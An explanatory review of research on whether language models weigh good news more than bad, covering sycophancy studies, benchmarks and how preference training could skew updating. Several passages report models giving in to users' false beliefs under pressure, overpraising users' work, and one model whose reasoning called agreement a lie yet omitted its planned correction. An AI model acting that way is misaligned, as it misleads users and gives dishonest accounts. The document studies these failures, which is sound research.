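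The recorded salary is the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation in a given area, and employers may pay more. If they pay AI specialists an unusually large premium, the models' estimates may be closer to real salaries than the records suggest. Trabelsi and colleagues found a similar bias in a second test, where the models overestimated the number of degrees and other qualifications awarded, by 28% more for AI programmes than for other computing programmes. More AI degrees aren't obviously a good outcome for anyone, so the two results together suggest a bias towards AI rather than towards good news in general.

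Models have also expressed favourable attitudes to AI's future. For *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues*, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) gave seven models 39 questions around New Year 2024 about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The questions covered topics such as excitement, trust and expected benefits. On a scale from 1 to 5 (most positive), the models averaged 3.77, compared with 2.97 for three groups of people, mostly from Serbia. These models are now very old, and the scale measures attitudes rather than probabilities. The people were volunteers from two universities and a community of futurists, so they may not represent the general public.

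The models look less hopeful when the question is about catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. But the researchers' mean was 16.2%, because some gave very high figures, while the models' mean was 10.2%. Whether the models seem more pessimistic than the researchers therefore depends on the statistic, as does the direction of the bias in analysts' forecast errors.

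The models may be repeating published estimates. In 18% of their explanations, they mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. Kauk also asked only for the chance that the catastrophe happens. A model that overestimates the chance of whatever outcome a question names would look pessimistic about extinction and optimistic about a new shop. Asking for the chance that humanity avoids such a catastrophe would test for this.

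### One extra sentence

These results all concern how high the estimates were, but Cho and Koshiyama also measured how new information changed them. They added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario and compared the estimates from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with those the models gave for the original. The favourable sentence raised the estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10.

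The distance between a model's answers after the two sentences was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet, so GPT-5.4 must have moved by about 13 points on good news and 7 on bad news, and Sonnet by about 15 and 10. Both models' estimates of success averaged close to 50%, where a rise and a fall of the same number of points are almost equal in log-odds. From 50%, GPT-5.4's moves would be 0.53 in log-odds after good news and 0.28 after bad news, and Sonnet's would be 0.62 and 0.41. The difference between the moves after good and bad news is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of scale.

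It could easily come from the sentences, because the researchers did not match the good and bad news in strength. In a scenario about a startup, the good news was that it had kept several customers for multiple contract cycles. The bad news was that its expenses had been growing almost as quickly as its revenue, which is mild because revenue was still growing faster. Another pair contrasted a founder who had ten years of experience in the industry with one who had never worked on a startup. If most founders, including the successful ones, have never worked on a startup before, learning this about one of them should hardly change the estimate.

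A small difference in strength between the favourable and unfavourable sentences would be enough to explain the larger moves on good news. GPT-5.4's average moves would be exactly right from a starting point of 50% if the favourable sentences had a likelihood ratio of 1.7 and the unfavourable ones a ratio of 1/1.33. Both models moved further on good news, which also fits this explanation because they read the same sentences. However, a good-news asymmetry shared by the two models would produce the same result.

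If all the estimates were of success, a bias towards answering "yes" could also explain the result. The benchmark's questions about failure could be used to test this. If the models really give good news more weight, the favourable sentence should have the larger effect on those answers too.

Cho and Koshiyama found that GPT-5.4's score stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative whichever sentence they added. They interpret this as a bias that persists when the context changes. But a sentence that raises the chance of success should lower the chance of failure by the same amount, so the score should stay the same even if a model responds strongly to the news.

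### When more evidence moves an estimate the wrong way

Another part of the benchmark tests whether estimates keep moving in the same direction as evidence mounts. It has 96 questions in ladders of four, and the evidence within each ladder points more and more strongly one way. The estimated probability of an outcome should rise at each step if the evidence supports it and fall if the evidence counts against it.

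The five models with complete results moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the steps in English. The three models tested in ten languages did so in 26% to 47% of steps. A model that ignored the evidence and answered at random would move the wrong way about half the time. The five models with complete results made a simpler error, rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone, in at most 10% of cases in English.

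The paper counts reversals without giving their size, so a reversal of one point counts as much as one of twenty. If a step adds little evidence, ordinary variation between a model's answers could cause a reversal. Even so, when reversals are this frequent, a single pair of answers is very weak evidence of whether a model updates unevenly. The paper also combines ladders in which the probability should rise with ladders in which it should fall. Reporting them separately, and by whether the outcome was desirable, would show whether reversals are more common after good news or bad news.

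## Agreement with the user and the news the user hopes for

Cho and Koshiyama tested models on shops and exams, with instructions that made the model an outside observer of other people's plans. In ordinary use, people often ask about their own plans and hope to hear that those plans will work. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards what the user believes or wants, further than the evidence in the user's words warrants. Since most users want the good outcome, a sycophantic model will usually move towards good news. It can then seem to update faster on good news than on bad, although it would have moved the other way for a user with the opposite view.

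### Hopeful and fearful users

Suppose a user has applied for a research grant, and a model estimates a 50% chance of success. The user then shares a referee's report, which is either favourable (likelihood ratio 4) or unfavourable (likelihood ratio 1/4), and adds either "I think I'll get it" or "I don't think I'll get it". An experimenter has chosen this remark at random, so it carries no information about the grant.

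One model has a good-news asymmetry and gives bad news half the weight it should have in log-odds. Another weighs good and bad news correctly but then doubles the odds of whatever the user expects.

| Report | User | Correct answer | Model that favours good news | Model that follows the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Hopeful | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| Unfavourable | Hopeful | 20% | 33% | 33% |
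| Favourable | Fearful | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Unfavourable | Fearful | 20% | 33% | 11% |

If all the users are hopeful, the model that follows the user looks more biased towards good news than the model that really favours good news. Its log-odds rise by 2.08 after the favourable report and fall by 0.69 after the unfavourable one, while the other model's rise by 1.39 and fall by 0.69. If all the users are fearful, the log-odds of the model that follows the user rise by 0.69 and fall by 2.08, while the other model's change by the same amounts as with hopeful users.

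The result also depends on when the user makes the remark. If the user had sounded hopeful from the start, the sycophantic model would have begun at 67%, and each report would have moved it by 1.39. Its sycophancy would then be a level bias. It looks like an asymmetry only when the user expresses the hope while sharing the news, as people often do.

A fearful applicant expects to fail but still wants the grant, so a model cannot follow both the user's belief and the user's wish. A model that comforted everyone would raise its estimates for hopeful and fearful applicants alike, and it would look biased towards good news in all four conversations. Distinguishing comfort from that bias requires a user who wants the bad outcome, such as a rival for the same grant.

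### The same opinion from a stranger and from the user

Atwell and colleagues measured how far models follow a user's stated belief. From each model's own prior and likelihoods, they calculated the answer that Bayes' rule requires, then compared it with the model's answer to three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the evidence. The second added that someone, identified by a common first name, believed the outcome would occur, and the third attributed that belief to the user. For example, if the required answer is 50% and the model gives 55% on the evidence alone but 65% when told that the user believes the outcome will occur, the user's opinion has raised the model's error from 5 points to 15.

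The models predicted how half-finished negotiations and other conversations would end, judged whether actions were moral, and judged whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The table shows how far each opinion moved their answers, in log-odds:

| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Extra effect if the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
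| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every model gave the user's opinion more weight than the stranger's. The extra effect would raise an estimate of 50% to 76% for the smallest Llama model, but only to 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5. All the models are small or old, and the highest figure is not robust, since the smallest Llama model's extra effect fell from 1.16 to 0.35 in log-odds with five sampled answers to each question.

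The user's opinion sometimes made the answers more Bayesian. In GPT-4o mini, it raised the error by about 10 percentage points where the model's answer was already too high, and lowered it by about 10 where the answer was too low. This is close to inevitable, because the user always predicted that the outcome would occur, and any upward shift makes high estimates worse and low ones better.

The experiment can't show whether models follow hopeful users more than fearful ones. No user predicted that the outcome would not occur, and in two of the three tasks a language model wrote evidence meant to suggest that it would, so the user and the evidence usually agreed. The users also gave only predictions and didn't say what they wanted to happen.

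Atwell and colleagues then trained the smallest Llama model on 600 of its own most consistent answers. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The model treated the two sources more alike after training, partly because it had become more responsive to strangers.

### When moving towards the user is correct

A user's opinion can be good evidence. A shop owner, for example, knows things about their customers that never come up in the conversation, and a model would be wrong to ignore their view. If a user's yes-or-no predictions are right 60% of the time, their opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should move a model by 0.41 in log-odds, as long as it adds to what the model already knows. GPT-4o mini's total movement towards the user, 0.40, would be about right for such a person. The smallest Llama model's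 movement would be right only for a user who is correct 76% of the time. The comparison with a stranger shows that models weigh the two opinions differently, but not how much weight either opinion deserves.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) reduced this problem by using 349 claims about which a user is unlikely to know anything a model doesn't, such as that daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. Language models wrote 32 prompts for each claim, some as believers and some as sceptics, and the researchers discarded any prompt that contained new evidence. Other models then estimated how strongly each prompt and reply supported the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds against the prompt's.

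On the August 2026 leaderboard, the scores of leading models ranged from +1 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored +16 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored +7. For a model with a score of +28, the probability it gives a claim could rise from about 40% to 60% when the user puts the claim at 80% instead of 20%. The scores rose to between +17 and +70 when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, such as writing a sign that repeats an exaggerated health statistic.

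The models' ranking is more reliable than their scores. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on the prompts GPT-5.4-mini wrote than on those Gemini 3 Flash wrote, so a score of +1 doesn't prove that a model never follows the user.

Unlike Atwell and colleagues, Botas and colleagues included both believers and sceptics, so a constant tendency to say "yes" would not raise the score. However, they fitted one slope to both groups together. They could label each claim by whether the user would welcome it, then fit separate slopes for optimists, who believe the welcome answer, and pessimists, who fear the unwelcome one. A steeper slope for optimists would mean that models follow them more readily than pessimists.

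### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

A model could also score zero by never changing its answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that this is a real danger, because deferring to users is part of a more general and mostly useful tendency to revise answers based on the prompt.

In one study, four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, but with an added sentence in which one of several sources endorsed a plausible wrong option. The user's opinion changed the models' answers more often than an unqualified stranger's, which is consistent with Atwell and colleagues' results, but far less often than an expert, a textbook or the result of a lookup tool. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a professor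 endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answers switched to the professor's option more often than the user's.

The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, so agreeing could not please the user. The user's false claim still moved the models about as far as before. This is evidence against the idea that models agree only when there is someone to please. It doesn't rule out that they learned to agree by pleasing people in training and kept doing so even when the user wouldn't see the answer.

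Models that adopted fewer suggestions from users also adopted fewer from credible sources, which are better evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions that the models had got wrong, so Opus 5 missed many corrections. Telling models not to be sycophantic also made them follow credible sources less.

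To look for a shared cause inside the models, the researchers identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions in Llama-3.1-8B, that most supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. Before this change, a correct suggestion raised the model's log-odds for that answer by 5.91 if it came from the user and 6.14 if it came from a reliable source. Afterwards, the rises were 2.95 and 2.86. When the researchers searched for the weights behind responses to reliable sources, using no examples of sycophancy, they found 39% of the same weights. A search based on recalling facts found 1%.

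These figures also suggest that the original model gave too much weight to both. A source that is right nine times in ten, and whose mistakes fall evenly on three wrong options, has a likelihood ratio of 27, or 3.3 in log-odds. Not every source in the experiment had a stated accuracy of 90%. But the user's unsupported opinion deserved much less weight than 3.3, and the model gave it almost as much as it gave the reliable sources.

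A model can resist false claims without resisting corrections as strongly. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) asked models questions about images, then challenged their answers with true and false assertions. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false assertions least but also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely but accepted substantially more corrections. The link that Shapira and colleagues found is therefore a tendency across models, with exceptions.

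### Wishes that carry no evidence

Wishes provide a sharper test of the idea that sycophancy is updating. An opinion about a science question might be informative, but a wish is not, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Shapira and colleagues included remarks such as "I really want the answer to be B" when they checked whether removing the weights reduced other forms of sycophancy. They also tried an instruction to avoid being overly agreeable. The rates below show how often the user's remark changed a correct answer:

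| Model | User's remark | No instruction | Told to avoid being agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Belief | 57.4% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wish | 57.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wish | 73.6% | 41.8% |

Without the instruction, wishes swayed both models at least as often as beliefs did, which reasonable updating can't justify. But some of the remarks, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", are close to requests, and the models may have complied without treating the answer as true. The instruction also reduced the effect of wishes more than the effect of beliefs in both models, which would make sense if they treated a belief partly as evidence and a wish mostly as a request.

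These results come from small open models answering exam questions. In the fraud experiment described earlier, Powdthavee found that an investor's enthusiasm did not soften models' warnings, so a user's hopes may influence models much less when going along with them would obviously harm the user.

### Users who keep insisting

Many users argue when they dislike an answer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who holds a false belief and gives a new one-sentence argument after every reply. Each conversation ended when the tested model endorsed the belief, or after 25 turns. Half of the 200 topics were factual errors, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and half were stereotypes about groups of people.

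| Model | Gave in on facts, within 5 turns / 25 turns | Gave in on stereotypes, within 5 turns / 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% / 65% | 0% / 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% / 74% | 9% / 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% / 92% | 30% / 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% / 97% | 41% / 62% |

The figures for facts include the 2% to 8% of cases where the model's first answer was already wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, but a human checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.

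A small error at each turn could cause such a collapse. If a user is right 60% of the time, their opinion should be given a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but only once, even if they repeat it. A model that started with a 1% probability that the user was right and counted each of 24 challenges as an independent opinion would end at 99.4%.

Repetition alone seems to persuade models much less. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues repeated each of 100 false statements 50 times to seven models that are now old. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of the statements at first and 18 by the last repetition, sometimes switching back and forth in between. It affirmed falsehoods in 12.3% of its replies overall, compared with 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model. Tang and colleagues also found that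 arguments written in advance persuaded DeepSeek V4 Pro within five turns in 20% of cases, compared with 50% when the simulated user responded to what the model had just written.

Even so, mild doubt has some effect. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when given explicit false claims.

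The reasoning that some models write before they answer suggests that they agree to please the user, not because they have updated. When models gave in on facts, their reasoning still contained the correct fact in 50% to 83% of cases. In one conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a correction, but left it out of the reply. Tang and colleagues conclude that models often know the answer and choose to please the user. That fits the traffic-light case well, but finding a fact in a model's reasoning doesn't show how probable the model would have rated it if asked.

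Emotional appeals weakened the models' positions in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 20.0% for appeals to bad logic and 21.6% for plain disagreement. Emotional appeals usually contain the least evidence, so this too is hard to explain as updating on evidence. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when a model's position was already weakening.

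*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warm raised their error rates by 6.8 percentage points on plain questions, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed emotion. Emotion therefore added only 1.1 points to the increase seen with a false belief alone.

Nobody in these experiments had a reason to want it to be true that traffic lights weigh cars. In real conversations, people probably argue more with answers they don't want. Suppose a model gives in to half of all objections, whether they call for a higher or a lower estimate. If a founder objects every time the model lowers its estimate and never when the model raises it, the final estimates will reflect all of the good news but only half of the bad. This good-news asymmetry would come from the founder's choice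 of when to object. An experimenter can remove it by objecting equally often to rises and falls.

### Praise for the user's own work

Feedback on a user's work is news about the user personally, like the rankings on intelligence and looks that people received in the experiments. Shapira and colleagues tested whether inflated feedback has the same cause as factual sycophancy. Removing the 1,000 weights reduced factual sycophancy in both Llama and Qwen, but it did not make their feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems less positive. The average positivity score rose from 49.4 to 49.9 in Llama and from 42.2 to 47.9 in Qwen. Removing the weights also had little effect on how readily the models validated users in conversations about personal problems.

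This is the researchers' main reason for doubting that sycophancy is a single failure. The scores for arguments move in steps of about 4.5 points, which suggests that the researchers used only 22 arguments and could have missed a moderate improvement. But if deference and flattery have different causes, a model that sticks to the facts when users disagree could still overpraise their poems.

Agreeing with the user can also mean giving them bad news. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes asking an AI tool for feedback on a poem. The tool praised the poem, then agreed when Illingworth called it trash. A model that favored good news over agreement would have defended the poem. One anecdote can't establish how common this is, but it would be easy to test by having half of the users claim to love their poem and half claim to hate it.

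When a model praises too readily, users should give its praise less weight than its criticism. The models that Ho and colleagues tested approved 92% of sound research proposals and 74% of unsound ones. A user who thinks a proposal has a 50% chance of being sound should therefore raise that estimate only to 55% after approval, but lower it to 24% after rejection.

People seem to give more weight to good news about themselves than to bad news. Students in an experiment by Möbius and colleagues did this with news about their own ability, even though the good and bad messages were equally reliable. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people who had talked to agreeable models rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also trusted those models more and considered them less biased. An agreeable model can therefore make a user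 overconfident even if the model's own estimate isn't optimistic.

### Varying the wish and the news together

No published study appears to have varied both what the user wants and whether the evidence is good or bad. Powdthavee varied an investor's enthusiasm, but the evidence always pointed to fraud. Shapira and colleagues varied the answer the user wanted but added no good or bad news. Cho and Koshiyama added good or bad news, but no user had a stake in it. Their two models still updated more on the good news, so a user's stated wish can't explain that result. Jhang points out that EvolveCast, an earlier study of forecasts before and after news items, did not control the direction of the news.

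The grant example could fill this gap with a few changes. The experimenter would ask the model for a first estimate before the user reveals any interest in the outcome. The evidence would come from a screening test that predicts the result correctly three times in four, so that good and bad news are equally strong. The user would then express only a hope about the outcome, as the applicant in one group and as a rival in another, and would express none in a third. If the model updated more on good news for the applicant in all three groups, it would have a good-news asymmetry. If it updated more on whichever news the applicant or rival hoped for, it would be following the user.

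The experimenter should also include conversations in which the user reveals a wish but provides no evidence. A model that shifts its estimate towards whatever the user hopes for would do so here too. In another model, the wish might affect only the weight given to the test result, with more weight for results the user likes. That model's estimate would stay at 50% until the result arrived, so the bias would appear only after that.

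## How preference training could make updating uneven

If a model gives more weight to news that a user hopes for, preference training is the obvious possible cause, because it rewards answers that people like, and people often like to hear that things will go well. But if a hopeful answer always earns the same extra reward, training can raise every estimate and still leave the updates on good and bad news equal in log-odds. The updates become unequal when the extra reward, or its effect on the model, changes with the news.

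### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training usually begins with comparisons. A developer shows people, known as raters, two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer then trains a reward model to score answers so that the gaps between scores match the raters' choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model for this:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

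The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other, so answers with equal scores should each win half the time. If raters chose a hopeful answer over an equally accurate gloomy one 73% of the time, the reward model would learn to score hopeful answers one point higher. If they chose it 60% of the time, the difference would be 0.41 points.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. To stop the model from drifting into strange answers that happen to score well, the developer subtracts a penalty that grows as its answers become less like those of the starting model. This procedure is widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a separate paper from the one by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad on sycophancy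 as updating, build on a known formula for the ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ L)

L is the weight of the penalty, and ∝ means the products still need rescaling to add up to 1. When L is small, even a mild preference among raters can change the model a lot. Suppose raters prefer hopeful answers 60% of the time, the starting model gives hopeful and gloomy answers equally often, and L is 0.1. The bonus divided by L is then about 4, which multiplies the odds of a hopeful answer by about 58, so the trained model gives hopeful answers 98% of the time.

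Real training only approximates this result, because developers have limited comparisons and computing power. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. This method, called direct preference optimisation, leads to the same formula in the ideal case.

### When a bonus for hope makes updates uneven

Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to agreement with users' false beliefs. The calculations below extend it to good and bad news. They are idealised illustrations, not published results.

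A user asks whether a grant application will succeed, and the model answers "yes" or "no". Assume that before preference training the model samples its answers in proportion to its belief, so that a 50% chance of success produces "yes" in half of its replies. The share of "yes" answers can then stand in for a stated probability. If "yes" earns a bonus, the formula becomes

new odds of "yes" = old odds × exp(bonus ÷ L)

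Training therefore adds bonus ÷ L to the log-odds. In the table, this amount is 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.72. The evidence initially supports a probability of 50%, and the likelihood ratio is 4 for the good news and 1/4 for the bad news.

| When "yes" earns the bonus | Before news | After good news | After bad news | Log-odds up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 80% | 20% | 1.39 / 1.39 |
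| Always | 73% | 92% | 40% | 1.39 / 1.39 |
| Only after bad news | 50% | 80% | 40% | 1.39 / 0.39 |
| Only after good news | 50% | 92% | 20% | 2.39 / 1.39 |
| Only before any news | 73% | 80% | 20% | 0.39 / 2.39 |

A bonus for every "yes" raises the model's estimates but doesn't make its updates asymmetric. Measured in percentage points, however, the model seems to update more on bad news, because its estimate rises by 18.5 points after good news and falls by 32.6 after bad news. A researcher using this measure could wrongly conclude that rewarding hopeful answers had made the model pessimistic.

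A bonus that applies only after bad news does create a good-news asymmetry. Raters might give such a bonus if they wanted a model to reassure people after a setback but did not otherwise prefer optimism. Congratulating people too warmly after good news would have a similar effect. The last row shows the reverse. A model that encourages people when they first mention a plan, but answers accurately once it has some facts, would look biased towards bad news.

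In general, the two updates are equal if the average of the bonuses after good and bad news equals the bonus before the news. If the average is higher, the model updates more on good news, and if it is lower, the model updates more on bad news.

A fixed reassurance bonus would also raise the model's estimate of a good outcome after mildly bad news. News with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 should lower the estimate from 50% to 33%, but with the bonus it would rise to 58%. A model that merely gave bad news too little weight would never raise its estimate in response, so weak bad news could help researchers distinguish a bonus from underweighting. The estimate might not rise if raters wanted little reassurance after a small setback and more after a large one.

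The assumption about sampling matters when a model answers with a number. Asked the same question several times, a model might say 45%, 50% and 60%. Training can make the higher numbers more common, but in the ideal formula it cannot produce a number that the starting model never gives. If the answers form a bell curve in log-odds, and the reward rises steadily with the stated log-odds, the average shifts by

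shift = reward per unit of log-odds × variance of the answers ÷ L

The same reward therefore moves a model further when its answers vary more. Suppose the reward per unit divided by L is 1, and the answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 before the news and after good news, but 1 after bad news. Training then shifts the average answer by 0.25 before the news, 0.25 after good news and 1 after bad news. Good news still moves the average by 1.39, but bad news now moves it by only 0.64. The reward is the same in all three cases, and the asymmetry arises because the model's answers varied more after bad news. Researchers could check for this by asking the starting model each question many times and measuring how much its answers vary.

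### What raters and reward models favour

Research on raters has mostly examined their preference for agreement rather than for hopeful answers. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and looked for its origin in existing preference comparisons. Shapira and colleagues report that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to detect a related problem, where changes in raters' own state affect their choices. For example, a worried rater might prefer a more reassuring answer.

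A preference for agreement rewards optimistic answers only when the user is hopeful, and rewards pessimistic ones when the user is fearful. To measure a preference for reassurance, an experimenter could show raters pairs of answers that differ only in the stated probability, and compare their choices after good news, after bad news and with no news. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to those choices would directly estimate the three bonuses used in the averaging rule.

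A reward model can also learn preferences that most people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) experimentally isolated each of several features known to bias these models, and reports that across all of them the models' preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. A reward model could therefore favor hopeful responses even if most raters didn't.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Positive words scored higher than negative ones, as they should for that question. But in eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones, so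 those models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones.

The researchers suggest that the usual instruction to raters could contribute, because raters are asked which answer is better and never which is worse. When the researchers asked the reward models for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher. The slope was also steeper for negative words on average, though in only five of the ten models.

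The reward for a positive word therefore depends on the prompt, which makes it more plausible that any extra reward for hopeful answers could change with the news. But the experiment doesn't show which way it would change. If reward models give higher scores to gloomy words in reply to gloomy prompts, they might reward pessimism rather than reassurance after bad news. One-word answers about the best and worst things in the world are also very different from revised probabilities.

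Some of a reward model's preferences predate its training on raters' judgments. Developers usually build reward models from language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models inherit some of the original model's preferences. Reward models built from Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built from Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The Llama and Gemma base models already differed in the same way.

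The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many were not enough with a third family, Qwen. The researchers did not measure optimism, but if base models also differ in how much they favour hopeful words, two developers could use the same raters and still end up with different bonuses.

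The same paper shows how to work out the reward that would have turned one model into another. The logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one gives that reward, apart from a scale and a constant. For yes-or-no questions, the implied value of bonus ÷ L is the change in the log-odds of the hopeful answer from the old model to the new one. A researcher could calculate this value before any news, after good news and after bad news, then apply the averaging rule. This would test updates directly, whereas Cho and Koshiyama compared single estimates in base and chat models.

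### From the reward to the model's answers

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether a bias in the reward affects the model's behaviour. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a suggested answer or as a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

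They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This procedure, called best-of-N, selects more strongly for high scores as the number of answers grows. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and reduced it on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after full preference training than before it.

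These results support the link from reward to behaviour, but the reward favoured correcting the user on most of the prompts, so preference training doesn't always push towards agreement. The researchers prove that training makes a behaviour more common when it tends to occur in answers with a high value of exp(reward ÷ L). Under strong training pressure (a small L), a few agreeing answers with very high scores can therefore make agreement more common, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Training has little to amplify, though, if the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim. If agreeing answers earned a reward bonus equal to L, a 1% rate of agreement would rise only to 2.7%.

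Uneven updating may also depend on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares the mistaken beliefs in the prompt. Prompt writers could also favor answers that match their hopes. For example, a grant applicant might reward reassurance about the application far more than a paid rater with no stake in it would.

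OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives some support to the idea that users' own ratings can be a problem. It describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more eager to please. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

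OpenAI's usual checks had not caught the model's sycophancy. It did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects.

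The episode is evidence that a change in rewards can quickly make a widely used model more sycophantic, although OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It is weaker evidence of a lean towards good news because, by OpenAI's account, the model also validated doubts and reinforced negative emotions. It might have told a user who doubted a plan that the doubts were justified, which would lower the estimate of success.

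The closest evidence for a reassurance bonus comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, journal version). They rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models to imitate them. On questions with no personal context, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but happiness and anger did not change it significantly.

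To test whether warmth was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Error rates then rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates.

We would expect a larger effect with sad users if raters rewarded reassuring answers. But Ibrahim and colleagues scored answers for accuracy, not for how hopeful they were, and a sad user hasn't necessarily given the model bad news about the question. The models also learned by imitating examples, so the study doesn't show that raters would reward the same behaviour.

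Language models may lean towards favourable answers even without preference training. Ho and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of Qwen3.5-35B on their set of research proposals. The base version correctly rejected 19.0% of the unsound proposals and the chat version 19.2%, so both approved about four in five of them. This comparison covers only one pair of models and measures how often they approve unsound proposals. The two versions could still differ in how they update on good and bad news.

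The prompt had a larger effect than post-training. Under the stricter prompt, the base version rejected 98.7% of unsound proposals but recognised only 3.4% of sound ones. The chat version rejected 89.3% of unsound proposals and recognised 17.2% of sound ones, so post-training seems to have made the model's response to the prompt somewhat less extreme.

### Rewards for caution

Preference training could also make a model update more on bad news than on good news. Suppose raters punish a model for playing down warnings, so that "no" earns a bonus only after bad news. With the same numbers as before, bad news would lower the estimate from 50% to 8% instead of 20%. The log-odds would fall by 2.39 after bad news but rise by only 1.39 after good news. If "no" always earned the bonus, the model would again have a level bias.

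Developers train models to avoid harm, and this affects how reward models score replies. In one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues examined in 2025, the lowest-scoring replies to the question about the greatest thing ever were mostly slurs and words about violence, which the researchers saw as a sign of training for harmlessness. But giving such words low scores is very different from exaggerating a risk after bad news.

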